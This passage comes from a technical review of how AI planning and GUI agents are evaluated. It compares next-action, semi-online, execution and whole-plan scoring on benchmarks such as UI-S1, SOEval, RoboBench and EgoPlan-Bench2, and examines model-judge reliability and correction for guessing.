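|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 38.7% | 40.5% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% |

The agents ranged over 9 points in step accuracy and 25 points in task success. The formula predicts most of this difference, so the wider range in task success doesn't show that the better agents had extra skill at completing tasks.

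In the same study, agents did better on live phones than on recordings. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 29.3% of recorded tasks and 38.9% of live ones. The rates were 40.5% and 44.4% for UItron-7B, and 47.4% and 54.1% for UItron-72B. Zeng and colleagues explain that a live agent can go back and correct a wrong step, whereas an agent fails a recorded task if a single step doesn't match the recording. A live agent can also succeed by a different route from the recorded one.

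However, the live and recorded scores aren't directly comparable. Zeng and colleagues used only 86 of the 109 tasks in the live test, partly because of problems with automatic login. The live UItron agents had also received extra reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the only unchanged agent, matched every step in 32 of the 109 recorded tasks. If all 32 were among the 86 used live, its recorded score on those 86 would have been 37.2%, almost as high as its live score. The scoring differed too, since GPT-4o judged the live runs while the recorded test was scored by comparing actions directly. The results are consistent with agents correcting their mistakes, but they don't measure how often this happened.

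### How a semi-online test runs

At each step of a semi-online test, the model writes its reasoning and an action. If the action matches the recorded one, the test adds the reasoning and action to the model's history and shows it the next recorded screen. If the action doesn't match, the UI-S1 test ends the task, while SOEval, the version in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, continues from the recorded step.

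UI-S1 scores a model on how far it gets. If task i has tᵢ steps and the model matches the first sᵢ of them, then over N tasks:

Progress = (1/N) × Σ(sᵢ / tᵢ)

Task success = the share of tasks with sᵢ = tᵢ

Score = (progress + task success) / 2

Suppose a model matches two of five steps in one task before it diverges, and all five in another. Its progress is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and its task success is 0.5, so its score is 0.6.

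SOEval instead reports step accuracy over the whole recording. It isolates the history's effect more cleanly because only the history differs from an ordinary next-action test. Average step accuracy over five sets of recordings rose for all eight models in its main comparison, by 0.05 to 3.7 points. In another experiment, the researchers replaced varying shares of the recorded history with GUI-Owl-7B's own earlier correct outputs. The model's accuracy rose with the share of its own outputs, and the most recent steps mattered most.

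Models therefore do worse when reading someone else's history, but apparently only slightly. These experiments never gave a model a history containing its own mistakes, so they did not measure how much such mistakes would matter.

### Why the correlations disagree

UI-S1 reports an R-squared of 0.934 between its semi-online measure and success on AndroidWorld. For ordinary step accuracy, the R-squared was 0.470 on AndroidControl and 0.398 on GUI Odyssey, another set of recordings. The advantage was much smaller in the SOEval comparison, at 0.62 for semi-online step accuracy and 0.48 for ordinary step accuracy.

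SOEval changes only the history, while UI-S1 also changes the scoring by giving a model no credit for anything after its first mismatch. This makes its score more like task success, and some of the improvement may come from that rather than from the model's own history.

The text of UI-S1 also doesn't give the number of models behind its 0.934. Nine agents in its results have an ordinary step accuracy on AndroidControl, a semi-online score and an AndroidWorld success rate. Straight-line fits to AndroidWorld success across those nine give an R-squared of about 0.71 for the semi-online score and 0.50 for step accuracy. The semi-online score still predicts success better, but by less than the published figures suggest. Five of the nine are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and two of those five were trained on semi-online runs, so their training resembled the semi-online test.

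The SOEval researchers published the scores of all six models in their comparison:

| Model | AndroidWorld success | SOEval step accuracy | Ordinary step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.0% | 55.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 65.5% |
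| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |

Six models are too few to show which measure is better. Even SOEval's R-squared of 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with no correlation. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, ordinary step accuracy has a slightly higher R-squared than SOEval, 0.67 against 0.65.

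SOEval's closer agreement with AndroidWorld also depends largely on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. SOEval and the ordinary test rank the six models in the same order, except that SOEval puts this model above Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as AndroidWorld does. However, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* gives two SOEval averages for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66% in the data for the correlation and 54.84% in the main results. With the lower figure, SOEval's R-squared falls to 0.54 and it ranks the models in the same order as the ordinary test.

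Live scores for the same model also vary. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed 47.6% of AndroidWorld tasks according to the SOEval comparison but 30.4% when Yang and colleagues ran it. They raised its score to 39.1% by adding a written summary after each step. The correlation between step accuracy and task completion can therefore change with how researchers run the live test, even if the step accuracies stay the same.

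These results support using step accuracy to identify agents that are likely to fail in live use. They don't justify choosing between two agents whose scores differ by a few points, and they don't establish how much a semi-online history improves the prediction.

### Training can raise step accuracy alone

UI-S1 also trained the same base model in several ways. Reinforcement learning with recorded histories raised the model's step accuracy on AndroidControl from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its success rate on AndroidWorld rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%. On a set of live web tasks, its success rate fell from 28.8% to 19.8%. A version trained to copy recorded actions had a lower step accuracy, 56.1%, but completed 21.7% of the AndroidWorld tasks.

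With semi-online reinforcement learning, step accuracy reached 66.8% and AndroidWorld success reached 30.4%. This suggests learning from its own outputs helped the model act over several steps. The training also gave credit for later steps in a task, so the history wasn't the only difference.

Research on world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, offers a loose parallel. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that better one-step predictions don't always lead to better control. In a 2026 reproduction of a world model, lower one-step error coincided with worse long-horizon planning.

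This is only an analogy, because a world model's errors are in predicting what will happen next, while next-action accuracy measures whether a model picks the right next action. Unlike a model answering a next-action question, a planner that uses a world model may also search through many action sequences and choose one that looks good only because the world model mispredicted its outcome.

### What semi-online tests lack

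Neither semi-online test can measure how well a model corrects its mistakes, because UI-S1 stops at the first mistake and SOEval returns the model to the recorded path.

Both also count a valid alternative action as a mismatch. Wang and colleagues give the example of reopening a closed browser tab, which an agent can do with one keyboard shortcut or through the history menu. If the recording uses the menu, an agent that uses the shortcut finishes the task, but UI-S1's method would give it no credit from that step on. A test could accept both actions, but it would then need recorded screens for both routes.

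### What execution tests add and cost

Execution tests can measure repair, and *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters. It compares two ways of using multimodal models in a simulated household and a world of stacked blocks. In the first method, the model chooses the actions. In the second, it only answers questions about the image, such as whether one block is on top of another, and a conventional planning program works out the actions.

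The planning program did better on the blocks tasks, where reading the image accurately was crucial. The multimodal model did better on the household tasks, where Merler and colleagues found that common sense and the ability to recover from errors helped. A next-action test could detect common sense but not the ability to recover from errors.

*EmbodiedBench* has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, ranging from household chores to controlling a robot arm. An agent can write several actions at once and replan when one fails. The range of tasks helps to show whether an agent struggles with planning or movement. In early 2025, the leading models did much better on household chores than with the robot arm, a difference that an overall success rate would have hidden. GPT-4o did best with the arm, with an average success rate of 28.9%.

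*AsgardBench* (2026) removes most of the difficulty of movement to test how agents change their plans. Its 108 tasks vary the state and position of objects, so the same instruction can require different actions. For example, an agent told to put away a mug might first have to wash it. The agent receives images, a record of its actions and a simple signal of success or failure, but it has to work out from the image why an action failed. Models did much worse without images, which suggests that the test depends on visual information.

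To get these benefits, someone has to build the environment, reset it before every run and write a reliable check for success. This is easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen or on a live website, but simulators leave out some of the problems that can occur in those settings.

Judging success can also introduce large errors. Yang and colleagues used two model judges to grade agents on live websites. The agent built on GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 22.7% according to one judge and 36.7% according to the other, a 14-point gap that is larger than most of the differences between the agents compared. Researchers can learn more about whether an agent finishes tasks from an execution test than from a next-action test, but only if they can tell whether it finished.

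## Scoring answers when several are correct

Most planning tests grade a model against one recorded answer, even though there are often several correct ways to do a task. A model that picks a different correct action loses marks, and the penalty is much larger for whole plans than for single actions.

The tea task (A: fill the kettle, B: switch it on, C: add a teabag, D: pour the water, E: remove the teabag) has three valid orders, ABCDE, ACBDE and CABDE, and the film shows the first. Suppose a perfect planner chooses evenly among the valid actions at each step:

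| Recorded history | Valid next actions | Recorded next action | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | A or C | A | 50% |
| A | B or C | B | 50% |
| A, B | C | C | 100% |
| A, B, C | D | D | 100% |
| A, B, C, D | E | E | 100% |

This planner matches the recorded next action 80% of the time on average. It reproduces the full recorded sequence in 25% of attempts, because doing so requires making both free choices the same way as the person in the film.

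The gap grows when the order is freer. If n actions can go in any order, the planner matches an average of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n of the next actions and has a 1/n! chance of matching the whole order. For putting six items on a table in any order, these values are 41% and 0.14%.

### Five ways to score a plan

In the tea task, CABDE is a valid plan that starts with the teabag. ABDE leaves out the teabag, so it produces only hot water.

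| Measure | CABDE (works) | ABDE (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Position-by-position accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Overlap of action sets | 100% | 80% |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 2 | 1 |
| Dependency graph with a goal check | Pass | Fail |

Exact match gives credit only if the whole sequence is the same as the recorded one. Position-by-position accuracy is the share of places where the two agree. If the recorded sequence is ABCDE, CABDE agrees with it in the last two places and ABDE in the first two, so both get 40%.

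The overlap measure ignores order. If P is the set of actions in the plan and R is the set in the reference answer, then:

Overlap = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

This measure, also called intersection over union, ranks the two plans correctly. But it would also give 100% to EDCBA, which starts by removing a teabag that isn't there. Because a set doesn't record repeats, a plan that washes one cup gets the same score as one that washes three.

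Edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Turning ABDE into the reference plan, ABCDE, takes one change, inserting C. Turning CABDE into ABCDE takes two, deleting C from the front and inserting it after B. ABDE therefore gets the better score, even though it is the plan that fails.

A dependency graph correctly accepts CABDE, which obeys all the ordering rules, and rejects ABDE, which pours the water without first adding the teabag. The goal check catches actions missing from the end of a plan. For example, ABCD breaks no ordering rule but leaves the teabag in the cup.

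### Instructional video and action forecasting

In procedure planning, a model is shown the start and end of part of a task from an instructional video and fills in the actions between them. The standard measures are exact match, position-by-position accuracy and overlap. *Human Action Anticipation* (2024), a survey, credits all three to Chang and colleagues, and *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) still uses them on the field's three main datasets. The field reports exact match as "success rate", and *Open-Event Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (2024) calls it the strictest and most important of the three.

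The sequences in these tests are usually three or four actions long, which limits the number of valid orders but doesn't remove the problem. The film of the tea task yields three sequences of three actions: ABC, BCD and CDE. The perfect planner would match them 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, for an average success rate of 58%.

*RAP* (2024) argues that success rate and accuracy count plausible variations as wrong, especially when plans differ in length from the reference. It adds a score derived from edit distance, where higher is better. In its example, the reference is to add curry leaves, stir and add chilli powder, and the model swaps the two ingredients. The overlap is 100%, but the edit score is 33%. That score is too harsh if the order of the ingredients doesn't matter to the dish, which edit distance doesn't take into account.

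The forecasting test in *Ego4D* (2021) also uses edit distance. A model watches part of a first-person video and predicts the camera wearer's next 20 actions. It makes five such predictions, and only the one closest to the recording counts. The distance counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring actions, and researchers divide it by 20 so that 1 means nothing matched. *Intention-Conditioned Long-Term Human Egocentric Action Forecasting* (2022) explains that the measure allows for small variations because the distant future is uncertain.

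Allowing a model five attempts helps when several answers are correct, because it could list all three tea orders and get a distance of zero. But the rule also rewards a model for spreading its guesses, even though a robot can carry out only one plan.

Even with five attempts, scores are poor. The original baseline had a distance of about 0.94 for full actions (verb and noun together). *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Action Anticipation* (2023, since updated) lists two methods just below 0.86 on one set of videos, one of them from *Vision and Intention Boost Large Language Model in Long-Term Action Anticipation* (2025). A distance of 0.86 means that a sequence of 20 actions needs about 17 changes.

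Edit distance suits forecasting better than planning. The recording is by definition the right answer when a model has to predict what a particular person did next, but it is only one example of how to achieve the goal in a planning task.

Some tests compare wording instead of actions. RoboVQA, an early robot benchmark by Sermanet and colleagues, uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "put a teabag in the cup", the wrong answer "put a teabag in the kettle" scores higher than the correct answer "drop one into the mug" because it shares more of the reference's words. Luo and colleagues criticise such measures for ignoring whether a plan is physically possible.

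### Multiple choice and lists of accepted actions

Multiple choice is the easiest way to handle questions with several correct answers. A program can grade it, and the model can't lose marks for unusual wording. However, one of the options marked wrong may also be right. After the person in a film fills a kettle, for example, there may be two equally good next actions, but only the one they took is marked correct. EgoPlan-Bench2 takes its wrong options from the same task, so they could include the other good action.

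Human checks remove only some of the questions with several correct answers. An annotator who chooses evenly between two valid options will agree with the recording half the time, so half of such questions pass. If two annotators must both agree, a quarter pass.

The length of an option can also hint at whether it is correct. *ACE-Brain-0.7* breaks down scores on the first EgoPlan-Bench by the length of the correct option. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% when the correct option was the longest and 73.3% when it was the shortest. Claude Opus 5.5 and the ACE-Brain-0.7 model had gaps of similar size. Longer descriptions may be clearer, but models may also have learned that the right answer to a test question tends to be the most detailed.

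Another remedy is to accept any of several actions at each step, as AgentNetBench does for computer tasks. A dependency graph can supply the list of accepted actions, so nobody has to write it by hand. *ACE-Brain-0.7* defines the frontier of a task as the unfinished steps whose prerequisites are all done. After A, the frontier of the tea task is B and C. A test that accepts any step on the frontier would give the perfect planner 100%.

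### Graphs and simulators

Graphs are even more useful for whole plans, because there can be too many valid orders to list. Six actions with no ordering rules have 720 valid orders, but their graph is six points with no arrows.

Someone still has to decide which arrows belong in each graph. An unnecessary arrow makes the test reject good plans, and a missing arrow makes it accept bad ones. A graph also covers only the actions its author thought of. A person could heat the water in a pan, but the tea graph has no step for that.

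A simulator can accept any plan that reaches the goal, as long as the simulator includes the objects and actions the plan needs. If the simulated kitchen has no pan, or its pans can't hold water, the test will reject a correct plan that relies on filling one. No simulator exists for most of the real robot videos that researchers want to use.

A model judge can read a plan and work out what would happen without a simulator, but the judge can make mistakes. RoboBench combines a model judge with hand-made graphs.

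### How RoboBench grades whole plans

RoboBench calls its whole-plan questions Q1. The model writes its plan as a list of function calls, such as grasp(cup), from a fixed set of skills. A judge then gives the plan two marks out of 10, both rounded down:

Node correctness = 10 × (matched actions / reference actions)

Task completion = 10 × (state changes achieved / state changes required)

Score = (node correctness + task completion) / 20

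For node correctness, an action must match a reference action in its skill, its object and any other detail, such as direction. Partial matches get no credit, and "grasp" doesn't match "pick up". The action's position in the plan doesn't matter.

For task completion, the judge simulates the plan in four stages:

1. It examines the first frame of the video and lists the objects, their positions and any physical constraints.
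2. It uses the reference plan and the graph to identify the changes that the task requires, such as an open drawer or an apple on a plate. Movements of the robot, such as reaching and gripping, don't count.
3. It uses the graph to work out which changes must come before others.
4. It goes through the model's plan one action at a time, checks whether each action is possible, updates its description of the scene and records which required changes have happened. A change counts only if it lasts for as long as later steps need it.

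If each action in the tea task causes one required change, CABDE gets 10 for both node correctness and task completion, and its score is 1. ABDE contains four of the five actions, so its node correctness is 8. It gets credit for filling the kettle and switching it on, but not for the later changes, because they depend on the teabag in the graph. Its task completion is therefore 4, and its score is 0.6.

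The method gives full marks to a plan that takes the reference actions in a different order, but not to one that does the task with different actions. In one worked example in the judge's instructions, the reference plan scoops sauce with a spoon and pours it into a bowl, while the model pours it straight from the jar. The sauce ends up in the bowl, so task completion is 10, but none of the actions match, so node correctness is 0. The plan gets 0.5 even though it works.

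The formulas also don't penalise unnecessary actions unless one of them undoes something or blocks a later step. This favours long, thorough plans over short ones that leave obvious movements unstated.

### How RoboBench grades next steps

For its next-action questions, Q2, RoboBench has no graph or simulation. The judge compares the model's action with the one recorded action:

Score = (skill + object + parameter) / 3

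The skill mark is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The object and parameter (a detail such as a target or direction) can each get 0, 0.5 or 1. If the skill or the object gets 0, so does the parameter.

Suppose someone has filled the kettle and the recorded next action is to switch it on. The answer "put a teabag in the cup" is also valid, but it scores 0 because its skill and object both differ from the recorded ones. The answer "fill the kettle" scores 0.33 because it names the right object, even though that step is already done.

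An answer can get most of the marks while doing the opposite of what the task needs. In an example from the judge's instructions, the recorded action opens a drawer by its handle, but the model's action closes it. The skill, "push", matches, and the object and parameter each get half a mark, so the score is 0.67.

Q2 gives credit to some wrong actions that resemble the reference and no credit to some valid actions, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that 40% of the model's actions were right.

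### Whether RoboBench's judge agrees with people

Luo and colleagues compared the Q1 judge's scores with human judgements of the same plans and found a correlation (r) of 0.83. The correlation was 0.73 for a simpler model judge, which rated qualities such as how rational the plan was and whether it used the right objects. The two judges' scores therefore account for about 69% and 53% of the variation in the human judgements (r²).

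This is a clear improvement, but correlation doesn't show whether a judge scores every plan too high by the same amount. If a judge's scores were all 20 points above the human scores, the correlation would still be 1.

The researchers also had four models from three companies grade the same 200 plans. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.948 for node correctness and 0.854 for task completion. With a prompt that had scoring rules but no simulation, the correlation for task completion was higher, at 0.900. The simulation therefore didn't make the four judges agree more on task completion, though it may bring the judge's scores closer to those people give.

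These figures may overstate how consistent the judges are. Luo and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, another measure of consistency, as 0.790 for node correctness and 0.585 for task completion. Alpha could not be so far below this type of intraclass correlation if the researchers had calculated both from the same table of ratings.

Mistakes in the reference plans also affect scores. Corrupting 10% of the reference actions in 30 questions lowered a Claude model's score from 70.3 to 61.7, but a Gemini model's only from 79.7 to 78.6. The ranking of the three models tested stayed the same. Deleting 5% of the reference actions instead raised GPT-5's score by 8.4 points, putting it ahead of the Claude model. A lead of a few points could therefore depend on a small number of annotation errors.

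### A model without images outscores people

RoboBench's baselines are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 wrote better whole plans than people did, according to the Q1 scores, even when it couldn't see the images:

| Who answered | Whole plans, average | Explicit instructions | Implicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.5 | 59.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.4 without images | 73.7 | 74.9 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with images | 70.9 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
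| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with images | 79.3 | 79.9 | 61.4 |

The text-only model beat people in all ten categories of whole-plan question, from tasks for a single robot arm to navigation.

Luo and colleagues don't explain this result. They call the human scores an upper bound, which can't be right for these questions. They also argue that the text-only baseline proves that language alone can't solve RoboBench. That is true of the multiple-choice questions on perception and on where to touch or move objects, where the text-only model scored about 27% and 26%, but the whole-plan scores suggest the opposite.

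The text-only score is most likely high because a model can write many of the plans from the instruction and a general knowledge of how tasks go. The last two columns of the table support this. An explicit instruction names the object and the action, while an implicit one only hints at them, such as "I'm thirsty" instead of a request for a drink. The scene and the correct plan are the same for both. Without images, GPT-5.4 scored half as high on implicit instructions as on explicit ones, while people did equally well on both. Adding images raised GPT-5.4's score by 12 points on implicit instructions but did not raise it on explicit ones.

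General knowledge doesn't explain why images would lower the average. GPT-5.4 scored higher with images in eight of the ten categories. Most of the drop came from tasks that identify an object by a physical attribute such as shape, colour or size, where its score fell from 80.4 to 64.8. The unweighted average of the ten categories is almost the same with images (70.3) as without (70.2).

One possible cause is that a model without images can only repeat the description in the instruction, such as "the largest block", and the judge can accept this as the right object. A model with images may try to identify the block and choose the wrong one. If so, a model can score higher by not attempting the hard part of the task, which is identifying the object.

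People's low scores may reflect the scoring more than their ability to plan. A person who writes "pick up the cup" where the reference has "grasp" gets no credit for that action, and a person who skips obvious steps loses more credit. Luo and colleagues state in their appendix that the main results report node correctness, although the formula in the main text combines it with task completion. If the appendix is right, the published scores measure only how well the actions match the reference, and a working plan worded differently could score close to zero.

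It is also unclear what people did to get these scores. The description of the human evaluation mentions annotators judging whether candidate plans would work, but not writing plans of their own. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether models plan better than people.

### Low scores on next steps

People did even worse on next-action questions. The table shows the four groups that Luo and colleagues report:

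| Who answered | Explicit goals | Single-arm tasks | Materials | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.3 | 27.5 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4 without images | 37.0 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with images | 49.5 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 42.2 |

On single-arm tasks, all 18 models scored higher than people. A person who always named the right object but never the right skill would have scored 33.3, more than the 27.5 that people scored.

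People could probably follow the videos, but they seem not to have named the next step the way the reference did. RoboBench also has yes-or-no questions (Q3) about whether a step is complete. On single-arm tasks, people got 71.4% of these right, close to the best model's 75.8%, while the text-only model got 52.9%.

The required list of skills can't be the only cause of low next-step scores, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still scored below 40 on next steps in the ordinary-language version of RoboBench from *ACE-Brain-0.7*. That version also has a single reference answer for each question, and a correct answer can differ from it by naming another valid step or by describing a larger or smaller part of the same step.

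The same paper includes scores from LADDER, a 2026 benchmark for long robot tasks, which checks whether the next sub-goal is valid:

| Model | RoboBench next step (one reference) | LADDER next sub-goal (valid or not) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.7 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.0 | 79.5 |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 | 52.1 | 76.8 |

All four models scored much higher on LADDER than on RoboBench, and their ranking changed. ACE-Brain-0.7 led GPT-6 Astra by 17 points on RoboBench but trailed it by 8 on LADDER. ACE-Brain-0.7's training data included next-step examples from robot recordings, where the correct answer was the step that followed in the recording. This may have taught it how annotators divide up and describe robot tasks, which helps when an answer has to match a single reference.

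The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the table can't show how much of the change is due to scoring. But the table does weaken the conclusion that GPT-6 Astra is bad at working out what a robot should do next, because its low score on RoboBench may partly reflect valid answers that didn't match the reference answer.

Models still make mistakes when a test accepts any valid sub-goal. On LADDER questions where the robot had already finished at least one sub-task, GPT-6 Astra answered 75.4% correctly and ACE-Brain-0.7 answered 68.0% correctly. ACE-Brain-0.7's most common mistake was naming a sub-goal that the robot had already achieved.

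Very low scores on RoboBench's next-action questions are also weak evidence about whether a model used the video. In a separate run of the ordinary-language version, Qwen3.5-9B scored 22.4 with the video frames and 26.2 without them.

### How reliable the Agent Planning Benchmark's judge is

The Agent Planning Benchmark's instructions tell its model judge to check whole plans for "solvability" instead of "similarity" to the reference answer.

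Sun, Wang and colleagues tested several judges on 720 answers that people had already graded. They also picked out 267 correct answers, of which 213 followed the reference and 54, or one in five, differed from it and would have failed a strict comparison. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people about whether an answer was correct.

| Judge | All 720 answers | 54 correct answers that differ from the reference | 213 correct answers that follow it |
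|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 96.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without reference answers | 80.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

The main judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which was given reference answers. It wrongly rejected 4 of the 54 unusual answers (7.4%) and 4 of the 213 ordinary ones (1.9%), so it may be somewhat biased towards the reference. With only 54 unusual answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.4% runs from about 3% to 18%.

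Giving the judge a reference answer still helps. Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with people on 7.8% of answers when it had a reference and 19.2% when it didn't. Judges are apparently less reliable at assessing whether a plan would work when they aren't given a working example.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show why researchers have to test judges on wrong answers too. It accepted nearly all the correct answers, including the unusual ones, but a judge that accepted everything would do the same. The published precision and recall imply that it also accepted about 37% of the answers that people had rejected, compared with about 14% for Gemini 3 Pro.

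When Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with people, it was usually too lenient. It passed about 44 answers that people had failed and failed about 12 that people had passed. It showed little sign of favouring its own answers, because it overestimated its own correctness rate by 3.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6.7.

Compared with human graders, Gemini 3 Pro overrated the weakest model, InternVL3.5-30B, the most. It marked 40.0% of that model's answers correct, while people marked 31.7% correct. For GPT-5, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%. The gap between the two models was therefore 45 points under Gemini 3 Pro's grading and 55 points under human grading. Each model contributed only 60 answers, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the benchmark's published scores understate the differences between strong and weak models.

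## Comparing scores across the two kinds of question

Next-action scores and whole-plan scores usually come from different tasks, so a gap between them could come from the tasks as easily as from the format. Sun, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 12 models on the same 300 tasks in both formats. Each model wrote a whole plan for every task. Separately, it chose the next action after reading a recorded history that ended in the middle of the task.

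### The same 300 tasks in both formats

Every model scored higher on predicting the next action than on generating a whole plan. The average scores were 76.1% and 42.3%, a gap of 33.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23.1 to 44.7).

| Model | Next action | Whole plan | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 81.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 80.0% | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 72.3% | 14.7 |
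| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 58.3% | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 47.3% | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 32.7% | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 27.7% | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75.0% | 26.0% | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7% | 15.7% | 53.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.9 |

The three strongest models scored within a point of each other on next actions but ranged from 72% to 81% on whole plans. With 300 tasks, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 8.7-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whole plans is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real.

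The models ranked almost the same on both kinds of question. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.928, and no model moved more than three places. Either kind of question alone would have separated the strong models from the weak ones.

The confidence interval is for the average gap, and it was calculated as if the models were independent, although nine of the 12 come from three families. The gaps for individual models vary so much that a 95% prediction interval for a thirteenth model would run from about −5 to 73 points.

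*DualWorldBench* (2026), a test of delivery planning, includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Plus. The gap may be small for these models too, because the strongest of the 12 models in this experiment had the smallest gaps.

The gap also depends on where the recording stops. When Sun, Wang and colleagues stopped it early in the task instead of in the middle, GPT-5 scored 77.7% on next actions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.0%. Both scores are slightly below the same models' whole-plan scores, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. When the recording stopped late in the task, every model again did better on next actions than on whole plans, but GPT-5 did so by only 1.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro by only 1.0.

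The benchmark's headline scores average the step-wise results over horizons of one, two and three actions and use all 1,109 whole-plan cases. With these scores, the average gap is 27.3 points instead of 33.9, and GPT-5's gap is 2.9 instead of 7.3.

Thinking settings probably explain some of the differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro ran with a high thinking level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had thinking switched off. In the picture-based test by Feng and colleagues, reasoning before answering raised planning scores by 31 points, so Gemini 2.5 Flash might have had a much smaller gap with thinking on.

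Sun, Wang and colleagues also compared plan grades, which give partial credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade was only 0.116 higher for next actions than for whole plans, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had slightly higher grades for whole plans. But the grades aren't directly comparable, because a next action gets 0.6 for one minor error that doesn't break the solution, while a whole plan gets 0.6 when a key component is missing or wrong.

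### Why one score cannot be converted into the other

If every action had the same independent chance p of being right, a model would write a correct 12-action plan with probability p¹². The table compares p¹² with the actual results. Its last column gives the number of independent actions that would produce each model's whole-plan score.

| Model | Next action | p¹² | Whole plan | Equivalent number of actions |
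|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 17% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 20% | 80.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 3% | 27.7% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7% | 1% | 15.7% | 4.9 |

Twelve steps is only a rough estimate of the length of these tasks, because the published average of 12.5 covers all 1,109 whole-plan cases and these 300 may be shorter. They seem to be easier, since all 12 models scored higher on them than on the full set, by 7.4 points on average. But no other single length would make the formula fit, because fitting GPT-5's scores would take an exponent of about 1.6 and fitting Qwen3-VL-30B's would take one of about 4.9.

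Results by task length also show that no single conversion between the two kinds of score would work for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 wrote correct plans for 74% of the tasks with 6 to 10 steps and 75% of those with more than 20. If its error rate per step were constant, 74% on 8-step tasks would imply only about 39% on 25-step tasks. GPT-4o's score fell from 21% to 4% over the same range of lengths.

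One reason is that the next-action question tests only one action in each task, and some actions are harder to predict than others. Suppose a model always gets ten of a task's 12 actions right and gets each of the other two right 90% of the time. It then writes a correct plan in 81% of attempts. If the question tests one of the hard actions, the model scores 90% on next actions, and the formula predicts 28% for whole plans. If it tests an easy action, the model scores 100%, and the formula predicts 100% for whole plans.

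The judge is also stricter about next actions than about whole plans, and its rules for tool inputs differ. In the restaurant task, a whole plan can refer to "the number of bottles counted in step 3". A next-action answer has to give the actual number, and the judge treats a vague input as an error. The next-action score therefore partly measures whether a model reads its history accurately, which the whole-plan score doesn't measure.

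Even the requests differ slightly, because the whole-plan versions include facts that originally emerged during the task. The experiment is still the best available comparison of the formats, but it changes the request, history, answer and grading rule together.

### Correcting for guessing

The models in the matched experiment had to write out tool calls, so guessing would have gained them almost nothing. On a multiple-choice test it can account for most of a low score. If a model knows the answer to some questions and picks at random on the rest, the share that it knows is:

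Known share = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

GPT-4V's 32.63% on EgoPlan-Bench2, which has four options per question, becomes about 10%. GPT-6 Astra's 69.3% becomes 59%.

Correcting for guessing can reverse a comparison. On the yes-or-no questions that Luo and colleagues ask about whether a robot has finished a step, the best model scored 75.8% on single-arm tasks, which is higher than the 69.3% on EgoPlan-Bench2 before correction. Guessing alone gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so the corrected score for the single-arm tasks is only 52%.

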